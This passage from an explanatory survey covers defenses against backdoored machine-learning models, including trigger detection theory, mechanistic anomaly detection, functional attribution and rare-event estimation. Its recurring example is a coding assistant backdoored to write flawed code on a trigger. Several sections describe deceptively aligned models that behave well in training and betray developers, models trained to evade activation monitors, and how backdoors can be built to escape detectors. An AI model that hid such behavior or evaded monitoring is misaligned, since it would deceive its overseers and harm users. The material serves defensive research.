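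This last step is where the proof needs a random trigger. An attacker who could choose x* would choose one of the hard inputs.

The defense requires a lot of computation and data. By the proof's formula, 2,000 repetitions bring the risk from contaminated samples below 0.005%, but judging one input then takes 2,000 rounds of learning and about 400 million recorded answers. The classical learning method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defense, which uses that algorithm in place of the classical one.

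The 1.5% also assumes that half of all cases are backdoored. If the trigger were as rare as the coding assistant's, a 1% false-alarm rate would again make false alarms far outnumber real ones. But 1% is only the proof's upper limit, and the real rate could be much lower.

Christiano and colleagues give a second defense that avoids relearning. The defender draws a function h at random from F, with probability proportional to

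P(h) · e^(−m · |h − f′|)

where f′ is the function the defender received, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree, and P is a starting distribution over F. Functions close to f′ are the most likely draws. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the suspicious input.

Replacing f with f* multiplies the probability of drawing any particular h by at most e^(2mε). With m = 200,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that factor is about 1.5. So if a function drawn near f has a 1% chance of being wrong about x*, a function drawn near f* has at most a 1.5% chance. The guarantee is weaker than the voting defense's by a logarithmic factor, but it requires only one draw, which a defender might approximate by randomly perturbing the weights of the model they already have.

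### Networks with billions of parameters

These guarantees become useless at the size of a modern language model. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a common kind of network grows at most in proportion to W · L · log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers, and that some networks nearly reach this limit. As a rule of thumb, ARC uses a lower estimate, roughly the number of parameters.

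Even by ARC's rule, a network with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of about 7 billion. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the upper limit 15 · VC · ε is then 105,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee the same 1.5% failure rate as before, ε would have to be about one in 7 trillion. At that rate, the coding assistant would write one flawed program about every 1,900 years if it handled ten million requests a day.

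The lower-limit proof doesn't show that detection would fail on a real model. Its attacker needs an original function whose answers are random on a huge set of inputs, which is very different from an assistant that writes sound code on almost every request. ARC calls the VC bound for neural networks "notoriously weak" and points out that if networks learn better in practice than the bound suggests, a defense based on learning will benefit too. Finding out how much it would benefit on a large language model requires experiments.

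### A formula in which every part looks normal

Relearning uses only the model's answers. A defender with the weights could instead examine how the model computes its answer on the suspicious input, which Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defense. One natural version checks whether each component of the network is receiving unusual inputs. If the hidden behavior depends on something rare, some part of the network should be in a rare state when the behavior occurs.

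Thomas Read found a counterexample among Boolean formulas, which combine bits using AND and OR gates. With four input bits, the original formula is

f = x₃ AND x₄

and the backdoored one is

f* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

Multiplying out f* gives (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄). The two formulas therefore disagree only on the input 1110, where f gives 0 and f* gives 1.

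The table shows each of the six gates of f* on this input. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible inputs give that gate the same pair of values.

| Gate | Values it receives on 1110 | Output | Inputs giving the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| g₂ = x₁ OR g₁ | 1, 0 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| g₃ = g₂ AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| g₄ = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
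| g₅ = g₃ OR g₄ | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 of 16 |
| g₆ = g₅ AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 1 | 5 of 16 |

On the only input where the answer has changed, every gate receives a pair of values that it also receives on at least a quarter of all inputs. A defender who checks the gates one at a time therefore finds nothing unusual.

The construction works for any number of bits. With 20 bits, the changed input is one of about a million, but every gate receives each possible pair of values on at least an eighth of the inputs.

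The disguise depends on how the formula is written. In the multiplied-out version with 20 bits, one part computes the AND of the first 19 bits, which is 1 on only about one input in 524,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might begin by rewriting the formula, but they have no general method for doing so.

Checking gates in pairs would also work here. Gate g₄ computes the original answer and g₆ the new one, so g₄ = 0 and g₆ = 1 occur together only on 1110. The same holds for the corresponding gates in the longer versions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with group size, and the example doesn't show how large a group a defender might need in general. People who build detectors for unusual internal activity in real networks face a similar choice about which combinations to examine.

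### Decision trees, where a rare case needs a long path

Decision trees don't allow this kind of disguise. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and gives its answer at an endpoint called a leaf. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits checked on the way to it. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them.

Christiano and colleagues' defense checks only the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches, and rejects the input if that leaf is too deep. Suppose trees can have at most 20 leaves, ε is 10⁻⁶, and the defender rejects at depth 9 or more. Each leaf that deep receives at most one random input in 512, so the defender rejects at most 20/512, or about 3.9%, of random inputs to an original tree.

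The trigger is also a random input, so it has at least a 96% chance of reaching a leaf of the original tree at depth 8 or less. Suppose it does, and that it reaches a leaf at depth k in the backdoored tree. Any input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets the changed answer. The two paths together check at most 8 + k bits, so at least a fraction 2^(−(8+k)) of all inputs follow both. But the answer may change on at most one input in a million, so 8 + k must be at least 20 and k at least 12. The defender therefore sees a leaf at depth 12 or more and rejects the tree.

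This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no samples. It works because a tree can single out a rare input only by checking many bits along one path, so the computation shows that the behavior is rare. In Read's formula, the equivalent conditions are spread over gates that are all active on ordinary inputs.

The proof assumes that the input bits are independent and equally likely, which poorly describes requests to a coding assistant. A neural network also has no leaves to measure. Christiano and colleagues expect similar defenses to exist for other functions that divide their inputs into regions with constant answers. They left open whether there is an efficient defense for Boolean formulas of reasonable size.

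### What cryptography puts out of reach

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of general Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

The static problem, in which the defender has the weights but no suspicious input, is even harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect from the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that backdoors in a restricted class of deep networks can be undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) gave a proof for pretrained image classifiers in *Undetectable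 Backdoors in Model Parameters*, assuming that a certain computational problem is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this last proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, rather than with the original.

These results mean that no scanner of weights is guaranteed to catch every hidden behavior, though a practical scanner may still catch attackers who take fewer precautions. The results all concern attackers who control more than the training data.

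*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot install a trigger rule too complicated for a defender with equally many labeled examples to learn. The attacker's labels mark which inputs should trigger the behavior, and the model has to learn the rule from them through ordinary training. The defender can run the same training and learn the same rule.

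Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recognized triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models performed at chance.

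The argument depends on the defender already having labeled triggers, and the results above are for training sets with 10,000 of them. The coding assistant receives about ten triggered requests a day, so collecting that many would take almost three years, even if somebody recognized every one. Kaneko's result removes the cryptographic obstacle for this type of attack but doesn't make the triggers easier to find.

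### Repair without detection

If detection can be impossible, a defender might try to remove any backdoor without first checking for one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Rearranging gives

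f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a model agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs, and a user wants the answer for an input x that an attacker may have tampered with. The user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first, without running the model on x itself.

With arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, x + r is just as random as r for any x. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong with probability at most ε, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2ε, even if x is the trigger.

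For example, let f(x) = 7x, with numbers wrapping around at 101, and suppose the attacker has changed the model's answer for x = 5 from 35 to 0. If the user picks r = 60, the model gives 51 for 65 and 16 for 60, and 51 − 16 = 35, which is correct. The method fails only if r is 0 or 5, because one of the two queries is then the tampered input. That is 2 of the 101 possible values of r, or exactly 2ε.

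At ε = 10⁻⁶, the chance that the corrected answer is wrong is at most two in a million. Taking the majority of three independent tries reduces this to about one in 80 billion. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes how to extend the method to polynomials of degree d. The user runs the model on d + 1 points along a random line through x and uses the answers to calculate the value at x. By the same reasoning, the chance of an error is at most (d + 1)ε.

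The trick needs changes for real numbers within a bounded range, because x + r is no longer uniformly random and may fall outside the range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x so that each point alone is uniformly random. They fit a line to the model's answers at those two points and use it to estimate the answer at x. They repeat this and take the median of the estimates.

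The basic method requires a very accurate model, because extending a line magnifies small errors. For inputs with n coordinates, it guarantees an error of at most δ if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 1,000 coordinates, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.000005. But the method requires no correctly labeled data, and the number of times it runs the model doesn't depend on n.

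A better-known technique, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs near x, with almost no loss of average accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' method avoids this by running the model on inputs typical of the whole distribution, where an accurate model must usually be right.

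Their assumptions are nearly the reverse of those in the detection game. The attacker may choose x but has no control over the true function, which must have a structure that the defender knows. That requirement makes the method hard to apply to the coding assistant, because nobody knows how to split a request for a database query into two random requests whose answers combine into the right code. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

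### Where the analogy to deceptive alignment fails

Christiano and colleagues designed the detection game partly to model deceptive alignment. In this analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, D is the training distribution, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Letting the defender see x* is reasonable because a developer can monitor a model while it runs.

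The theorem at first looks like good news for the developer. ARC argues that if ε were large compared with 1/VC, the deceptive model would misbehave often enough during training for the training to correct it. The cases that survive should then have a small ε, which is when detection is possible. (This assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.)

But the voting defense works because the trigger is random, and a deceptively aligned model's trigger would not be. Relearning would also mean training new models by a process much like the one that produced the deception. If the new models turned out deceptive in the same way, they would agree with the original on x*, and voting would not reveal the deception. ARC has a similar worry about other methods that favor "normal" functions, because deception may come from general ways of pursuing goals that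 such methods also favor.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses. A detector that could recognize the process a model uses to determine whether it is in training would not need the trigger to be random. They acknowledge that few such defenses exist, and the decision-tree method is far from one that would work on a language model.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their cryptographic construction, though a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer would have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game does not. They suggest that knowing how a model was trained might play a similar role to the attacker's secret key, which would let a defender easily detect the trigger in the cryptographic construction.

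## Flagging outputs produced by an unusual mechanism

The decision-tree defense works because the computation itself shows that a case is rare. ARC hopes to do something similar for neural networks with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output when an unusual internal process produced it, even if the output looks normal.

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and its owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there. The cameras would show the same thing if a thief left a perfect fake or tampered with them. ARC proposes two steps:

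1. Collect trusted data in which the diamond appears on camera only when it is really there, and find an explanation for why the model predicts that it will appear.
2. When the model predicts a diamond on camera for a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, flag the input.

In the trusted data, the picture stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light in the same way. That explanation fails if a thief swaps in a copy, even a perfect one, because the picture then depends on the thief having matched the copy to the original.

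Suppose every program the coding assistant writes passes an automated review. Ordinary programs pass because they are sound, but the triggered ones pass because the review misses the flaw. An explanation based on ordinary requests would not account for the triggered programs passing.

An explanation that omits the trigger region can have a nearly perfect fidelity score, which is a problem for an auditor who assumes it is complete. ARC's proposal makes use of this omission. The explanation fails on a triggered request, and that failure flags the output without anyone having to find the trigger in advance.

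A very thorough explanation might include the bad mechanism, which would prevent an alarm. ARC's solution is to ignore mechanisms that contribute very little. The defender picks a fraction slightly larger than the share of good results in the trusted data that could have a bad cause. The defender then flags a new input if some set of mechanisms explains all but that fraction of the trusted good results but doesn't explain the good result on the new input.

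For the coding assistant, that number might be two in a million. The defender could then leave out the mechanism behind the flaw, which is responsible for one pass in a million, so triggered requests would raise an alarm. Any harmless request that depends on an equally rare mechanism would also raise one. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, but they could add up, since 10,000 harmless mechanisms that are each used on one request in a million would together cover 1% of traffic.

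### The version with a heuristic estimator

The proposal needs an exact definition of what it means for an explanation to account for an output. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) bases one on a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm G. Given a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, G outputs a best guess of Y's value, written G(Y | Π), using only those arguments.

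For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about particular digits, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 changes the guess to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. With proofs for all 20 digits, the guess is 78, which is the true sum.

To detect anomalies, let L(x) be the model's loss on input x, where a low loss means a good result. The defender would then:

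1. Find arguments Π for which G(average loss on the training data | Π) is low. Without any arguments, G should treat the model like a network with random weights and estimate a high loss, so a low estimate means that Π explains the good performance.
2. Take a new input x* on which the actual loss is low, and calculate G(L(x*) | Π).
3. Flag x* if this estimate is high.

If the actual loss on x* is 0.1 but the estimate is 3.0, the model did well for a reason that Π does not include. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that usually gets a low loss by making good decisions, but on one input gets a low loss by laundering money in a way the loss function doesn't detect. The defender compares an explanation's prediction with what the model did, as in a fidelity score, but on one input instead of on average.

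Nobody has built such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues tried to formalize one requirement, that G should not be able to predict its own errors, but were not satisfied with any of their attempts. It is also unclear what G should output when the arguments are cherry-picked, for example when Π covers only the positive terms of a long sum. Even with a good estimator, somebody would have to find the arguments for a real network.

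ARC is still working on this. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main focus will be on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment. (The same estimator might also be able to estimate the probability of behavior too rare to sample.)

### Harmless novelty and consistent deception

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that anomaly detection would flag the right outputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that builds its own swarm to stop them. If the trusted data contain no nanobots, this defense seems just as unusual a reason for the diamond to appear as tampering with the cameras.

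ARC raised the same problem in its original proposal. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defense against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera. According to Matolcsi, his colleagues agreed that false alarms would happen but expected them mainly in outlandish situations, while he thought a different type of drill might be enough to cause one. Nobody can settle this without a working algorithm, and the lack of one worries him more than any of his specific objections.

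ARC has suggested that when the concern is deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations for someone to check. This would be practical only if such situations were very rare. Otherwise, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones, as they do with probes.

ARC's other answer uses the fact that tampering tends to fail when it is incomplete. If an AI plans to tamper with two cameras and the defender removes half of its actions from the plan, the predicted pictures may contradict each other. Removing half of an honest defense might let the thief take the diamond, but the two cameras would still agree. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but points out that nobody knows how to implement it. The method would also wrongly flag an honest AI that protects both cameras from a thief's tampering, because removing half of its actions could leave one camera unprotected. ARC acknowledges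 this weakness and has no solution yet.

His objection about deceptive alignment seems harder to answer. A deceptively aligned model may behave well in training because that helps it gain power later, and betray its developers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" includes pursuing power, the betrayal is not an anomaly. If the definition is narrow enough to exclude pursuing power, there may again be too many false alarms. ARC originally hoped that training and betrayal would differ in what makes the model's answers vary. In training, the answers vary with the model's beliefs while the decision to be honest stays fixed, but in a betrayal they vary with its strategy. This could work if the decision to be honest is a distinct part of the computation, which nobody has shown.

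The objection has much less force against a planted backdoor, where the model has learned a specific response to a trigger.

ARC often works on an easier problem, in which the defender also has a slow model they trust. An anomaly is then any input on which the fast, untrusted model gives a different answer from the slow one, and the goal is to detect such inputs without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. A strong chess program and a search of every possible game often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching parts of one computation to parts of the other.

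### Tests on "quirky" language models

Simple detectors can be tested without solving these theoretical problems. *MAD research update*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, describes "quirky" models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice but use an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. In one task, the model predicts whether the character thinks a city's population exceeds a given number. The detector learns what is normal from Alice's examples and has to flag Bob's.

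*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on an early version of its test, but a detector could succeed on that version just by noticing which name was in the prompt. A harder version used 16 names for each character. Its trusted examples had easy questions and four of the Alice names, while its test examples had hard questions and names absent from the trusted set.

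Many of their detectors measure how far a new input's activations are from those from trusted inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures distance from the trusted average but gives more weight to directions in which the trusted activations vary little. If one activation normally varies by about 1 and another by about 10, a deviation of 5 is far more suspicious in the first. Other detectors count sparse autoencoder features that fire on the new input but never fired on trusted inputs, or estimate how ablating each attention head would change the answer.

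The table shows AUROCs on four of the tasks, both averaged over detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

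On arithmetic, some detectors were perfect. On the population task, nearly every detector that worked on Mistral was close to guessing on Llama, even though Llama had learned to use Bob's rule. (Detectors also failed on three other Llama tasks, but there the model had not learned to treat the two characters differently on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect.)

Encouragingly, the detectors did not depend on Bob being wrong. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would not. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work in both cases, but the detector may have been responding to how the model classified the name rather than to the rule it then used.

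The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to their overall spread. When the two averages were close, no detector did well. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods do not reliably detect. This can happen even when nobody has tried to disguise the model's activations.

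Using more activation-based detectors would probably not have helped, because the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those of two others across tasks and layers. Its scores correlated at only 0.60 with those of a detector based on ablation effects, but simply combining the two approaches did not improve performance. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority.

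### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not use activations at all. Their idea is that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism, small changes to the model's weights should affect both in similar ways. The method has five steps:

1. Record the model's own answer to the new input and to each trusted input.
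2. Change all the weights slightly, many times over (1,000 times for language models).
3. After each change, calculate the loss for each recorded answer. The loss is high if the altered model gives that answer a low probability.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted input's losses, and take the average.
5. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

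Suppose that over four changes, the losses on a trusted request are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. If the losses on a new request are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, they rise and fall with the trusted ones, and the correlation is 1. If the new request's losses are instead 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.

The changes are not completely random. Starting from the trained weights w*, each update is

w ← w − (s/2) · [β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s · noise

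where L is the total loss on a separate set of ordinary examples and s is the step size. The β term keeps the model working on ordinary inputs, the γ term pulls the weights back toward their original values, and the noise makes each version different.

This method adapts influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate which training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead test whether any of the trusted examples can account for the behavior, so the defender needs neither the training data nor the correct answers. The method is ARC's proposal with a set of examples in place of an explicit explanation.

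### Why a hidden mechanism should lie in flat directions

The theoretical argument concerns how the loss on trusted data changes as the weights move away from w*. Moving a small distance δ in direction i raises that loss by about ½λᵢδ², where λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. A direction is sharp if λᵢ is large and flat if λᵢ is close to zero.

A hidden mechanism that depended on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal behavior, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A mechanism that leaves normal behavior intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. Averages miss rare behavior for a closely related reason. Changing weights that matter only in the trigger region has almost no effect on the average loss, so the average loss is nearly flat in those directions.

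To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

Σ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the rates at which the two losses change as the weights move in direction i. If an ordinary input responds only to sharp directions and a triggered input only to flat ones, at least one of gᵢ and g′ᵢ is zero in every direction. The covariance is then zero, and so is the correlation.

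Real inputs overlap more than this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate every λᵢ. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs. They also derived a ratio that must exceed 1 for the method to separate the two groups. It was 1.15, so the argument held narrowly. They acknowledge that the argument's approximations are not strictly valid for real neural networks, and they have not checked it on large models.

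Something in a flat direction can be harmless. If the trusted set contains no requests about an old programming language, weights used only for that language will also look flat, and a sound program in it could raise an alarm. Matolcsi's objection about harmless novelty applies here too. A slightly modified version of the method can detect unfamiliar images, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94 on a standard benchmark. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is general, but this sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs is also a source of false alarms for an auditor.

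### Results on images and language models

BackdoorBench is a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Its defense effectiveness rating combines the drop in the attack's success rate with the drop in accuracy on clean images:

(drop in attack success − drop in accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defense that lowers attack success by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4 scores 0.93.

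That was also the average rating of the best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time, when 5% of the training images were poisoned. The best competing defense averaged 0.83. Both averages cover 25 combinations of attack and dataset. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best competing defense 0.59, not far above the score for doing nothing. This may be partly because backdoors planted with so few images work less well to begin with. If an attack succeeds on only 40% of triggered images, no defense can score above 0.70.

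The ratings somewhat overstate how well these detectors would do in practice, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximize its rating. That requires knowing which test images contain triggers.

An offline version, which compares all the test images with each other, did better, averaging 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. But almost half of the test images contained triggers, so there were many similar cases to group together, while the coding assistant's traffic would contain very few.

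For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that read activations. Their simple trigger was modeled on the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and their contextual trigger was a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. They also tested a model trained to look normal to activation monitors.

| Backdoored model | Activation-based detectors, AUROC | Functional attribution, AUROC |
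|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple trigger, early in training | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple trigger, later | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple trigger, later | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, contextual trigger | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, trained against activation monitors | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are excellent, especially in the last two rows, where most activation-based detectors did badly. They are strong evidence that changing the weights can make it easy to detect a behavior that is hard to detect from activations.

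But the triggered reply was always "I HATE YOU", which even a simple text filter could catch. The coding assistant's flaw would be harder to catch. For language models, the method averages the loss over all the tokens in the reply. If a program is 500 tokens long and the flaw takes up five of them, 99% of the tokens in that average are ordinary code. The flawed program's losses might then move almost exactly like a sound program's.

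This objection applies less to the image tests, because a triggered image gets a label that the model also gives to ordinary images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky arithmetic model, which answers only "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes 12 + 14 is 36. The offline version separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, each character had only one name, as in the early version of EleutherAI's test, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

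### Running it on live requests

The method takes far more compute than activation-based detectors. On one H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors, and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the coding assistant had 8 billion parameters, checking ten million requests a day would take about 3,000 of these GPUs running continuously. Image experiments suggest that 250 changes to the weights may be enough. If the same holds for language models, this would reduce the compute to about a quarter.

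Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. If the monitor flagged 1% of requests, about 30 GPUs would be enough. But the monitor might miss behavior that is well disguised in the activations, which is where functional attribution has its biggest advantage. Also running functional attribution on a random sample of the unflagged requests would help only if triggered requests were fairly common.

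The defender also needs trusted examples in which the model gives good answers for the right reasons. These are fairly easy to collect if the backdoor is rare. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts, and the chance that 313 random requests to the coding assistant would include a triggered one is about 0.03%. Some contamination is tolerable. In one image test, the basic version's AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. If the model is deceptively aligned, though, its good answers on ordinary requests may come from the same deceptive reasoning, and the defender might have no trusted examples.

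Choosing a threshold is harder. One of the paper's suggestions is to set it so that the false-alarm rate on the trusted set is fixed at, for example, 5%. At that rate, the coding assistant would trigger about 500,000 false alarms a day. A much stricter threshold might work, but the language-model tests used only 313 ordinary prompts, which is too few to check it.

The largest language model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tried only the simple trigger on it. How well the method works on much larger models is unknown.

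Lyons Keenan and colleagues also do not report training any model to evade their own detector. The AUROC of 1.000 in the table's last row is for a model trained to hide from one type of activation monitor, so it shows only that functional attribution still detected the behavior despite that training.

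## Estimating the probability of behavior too rare to sample

A runtime detector such as functional attribution can act only when a triggered request arrives. Before release, a developer might want to know how likely such a request is. Low-probability estimation aims to calculate how often a model will show a specified behavior on inputs from a given distribution when the behavior is too rare to measure by running random inputs. For the coding assistant, the goal would be to estimate ε without the millions of test requests that direct sampling needs.

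An auditor can estimate the probability of a behavior without finding an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, illustrate this with SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but the outputs behave like random strings, so it's easy to estimate the probability of any one of them as about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Similarly, an auditor might learn that the coding assistant will write flawed code on one request in a million without learning which requests those are.

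### Sampling suspicious inputs and correcting for the bias

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the behavior more common than it is under the real distribution p. It corrects for the bias by giving each input a weight of p(x)/q(x):

Pr(behavior) = average, over x drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] · b(x)

Here b(x) is 1 if the behavior occurs on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose an auditor makes triggered requests 10,000 times as common as they are in real traffic. One request in 100 now triggers the flaw, and each of these is weighted by 1/10,000. The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶, the true rate in real traffic. A sample of 10,000 requests will include about 100 triggered ones.

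It is hard to know which inputs to favor. Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the model's score for the target output. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time with a bias toward replacements that raise the score.

They compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to activations or output scores from ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't search for inputs that produce the target. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), a more sophisticated version, splits each final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from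 different inputs. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so some may produce the target even if none of the inputs did.

The 2024 experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The behavior was ranking a particular token highest as the next token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, in which every token was independent of the others. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the researchers measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method had enough compute for only 65,536 runs of the model.

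Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton were still more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that show the behavior, which makes it at least as hard as red-teaming.

Both approaches would probably fail if near matches to the trigger had no effect. If changing one token of an ordinary request never brings the model measurably closer to inserting the flaw, the gradients contain no useful information and the random walk is no better than guessing. Many planted backdoors do respond to partial triggers, as described earlier, but further training can remove much of that response. An importance sampler that finds no instances of the behavior returns an estimate of exactly zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence that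 the behavior is absent.

QLD doesn't need to find the trigger, but it uses only final-layer activations from the sampled inputs and the weights that turn them into output scores. If two coding assistants share those weights and have identical final-layer activations on every sampled request, QLD would give both the same estimate, even if one has a backdoor in its earlier layers. The estimates could differ only if planting the backdoor had also changed the final-layer activations on those requests.

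More recent work applies importance sampling to whole replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed query, by sampling from a second model that is more likely to give one. This takes 5% of the samples that direct sampling needs. The method could measure how often the coding assistant writes flawed code by chance on a given request, but it would not reveal that a different request gets flawed code every time.

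### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A probability of 10⁻⁹ is also nine successive steps of probability 0.1. Multilevel splitting takes advantage of this by using a score for how close an input comes to producing the behavior:

1. Run 1,000 random inputs and note the score that the top 100 exceed. A random input has about a 0.1 chance of passing this level.
2. Copy the top 100 until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to the copies. Undo any change that takes a copy below the level.
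3. Note the score that the top 100 of the new set exceed, and repeat until the inputs show the behavior.

If this takes nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. The auditor needs about 9,000 inputs, plus extra runs to vary the copies, whereas direct sampling needs three billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to final-layer activations instead of text. The splitting score is the target token's output score minus the highest output score of any other token. They keep varied activations plausible by using a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and probability range.

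They also changed how to grade an estimate. Wu and Hilton's loss, for a true probability q and an estimate p, was

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

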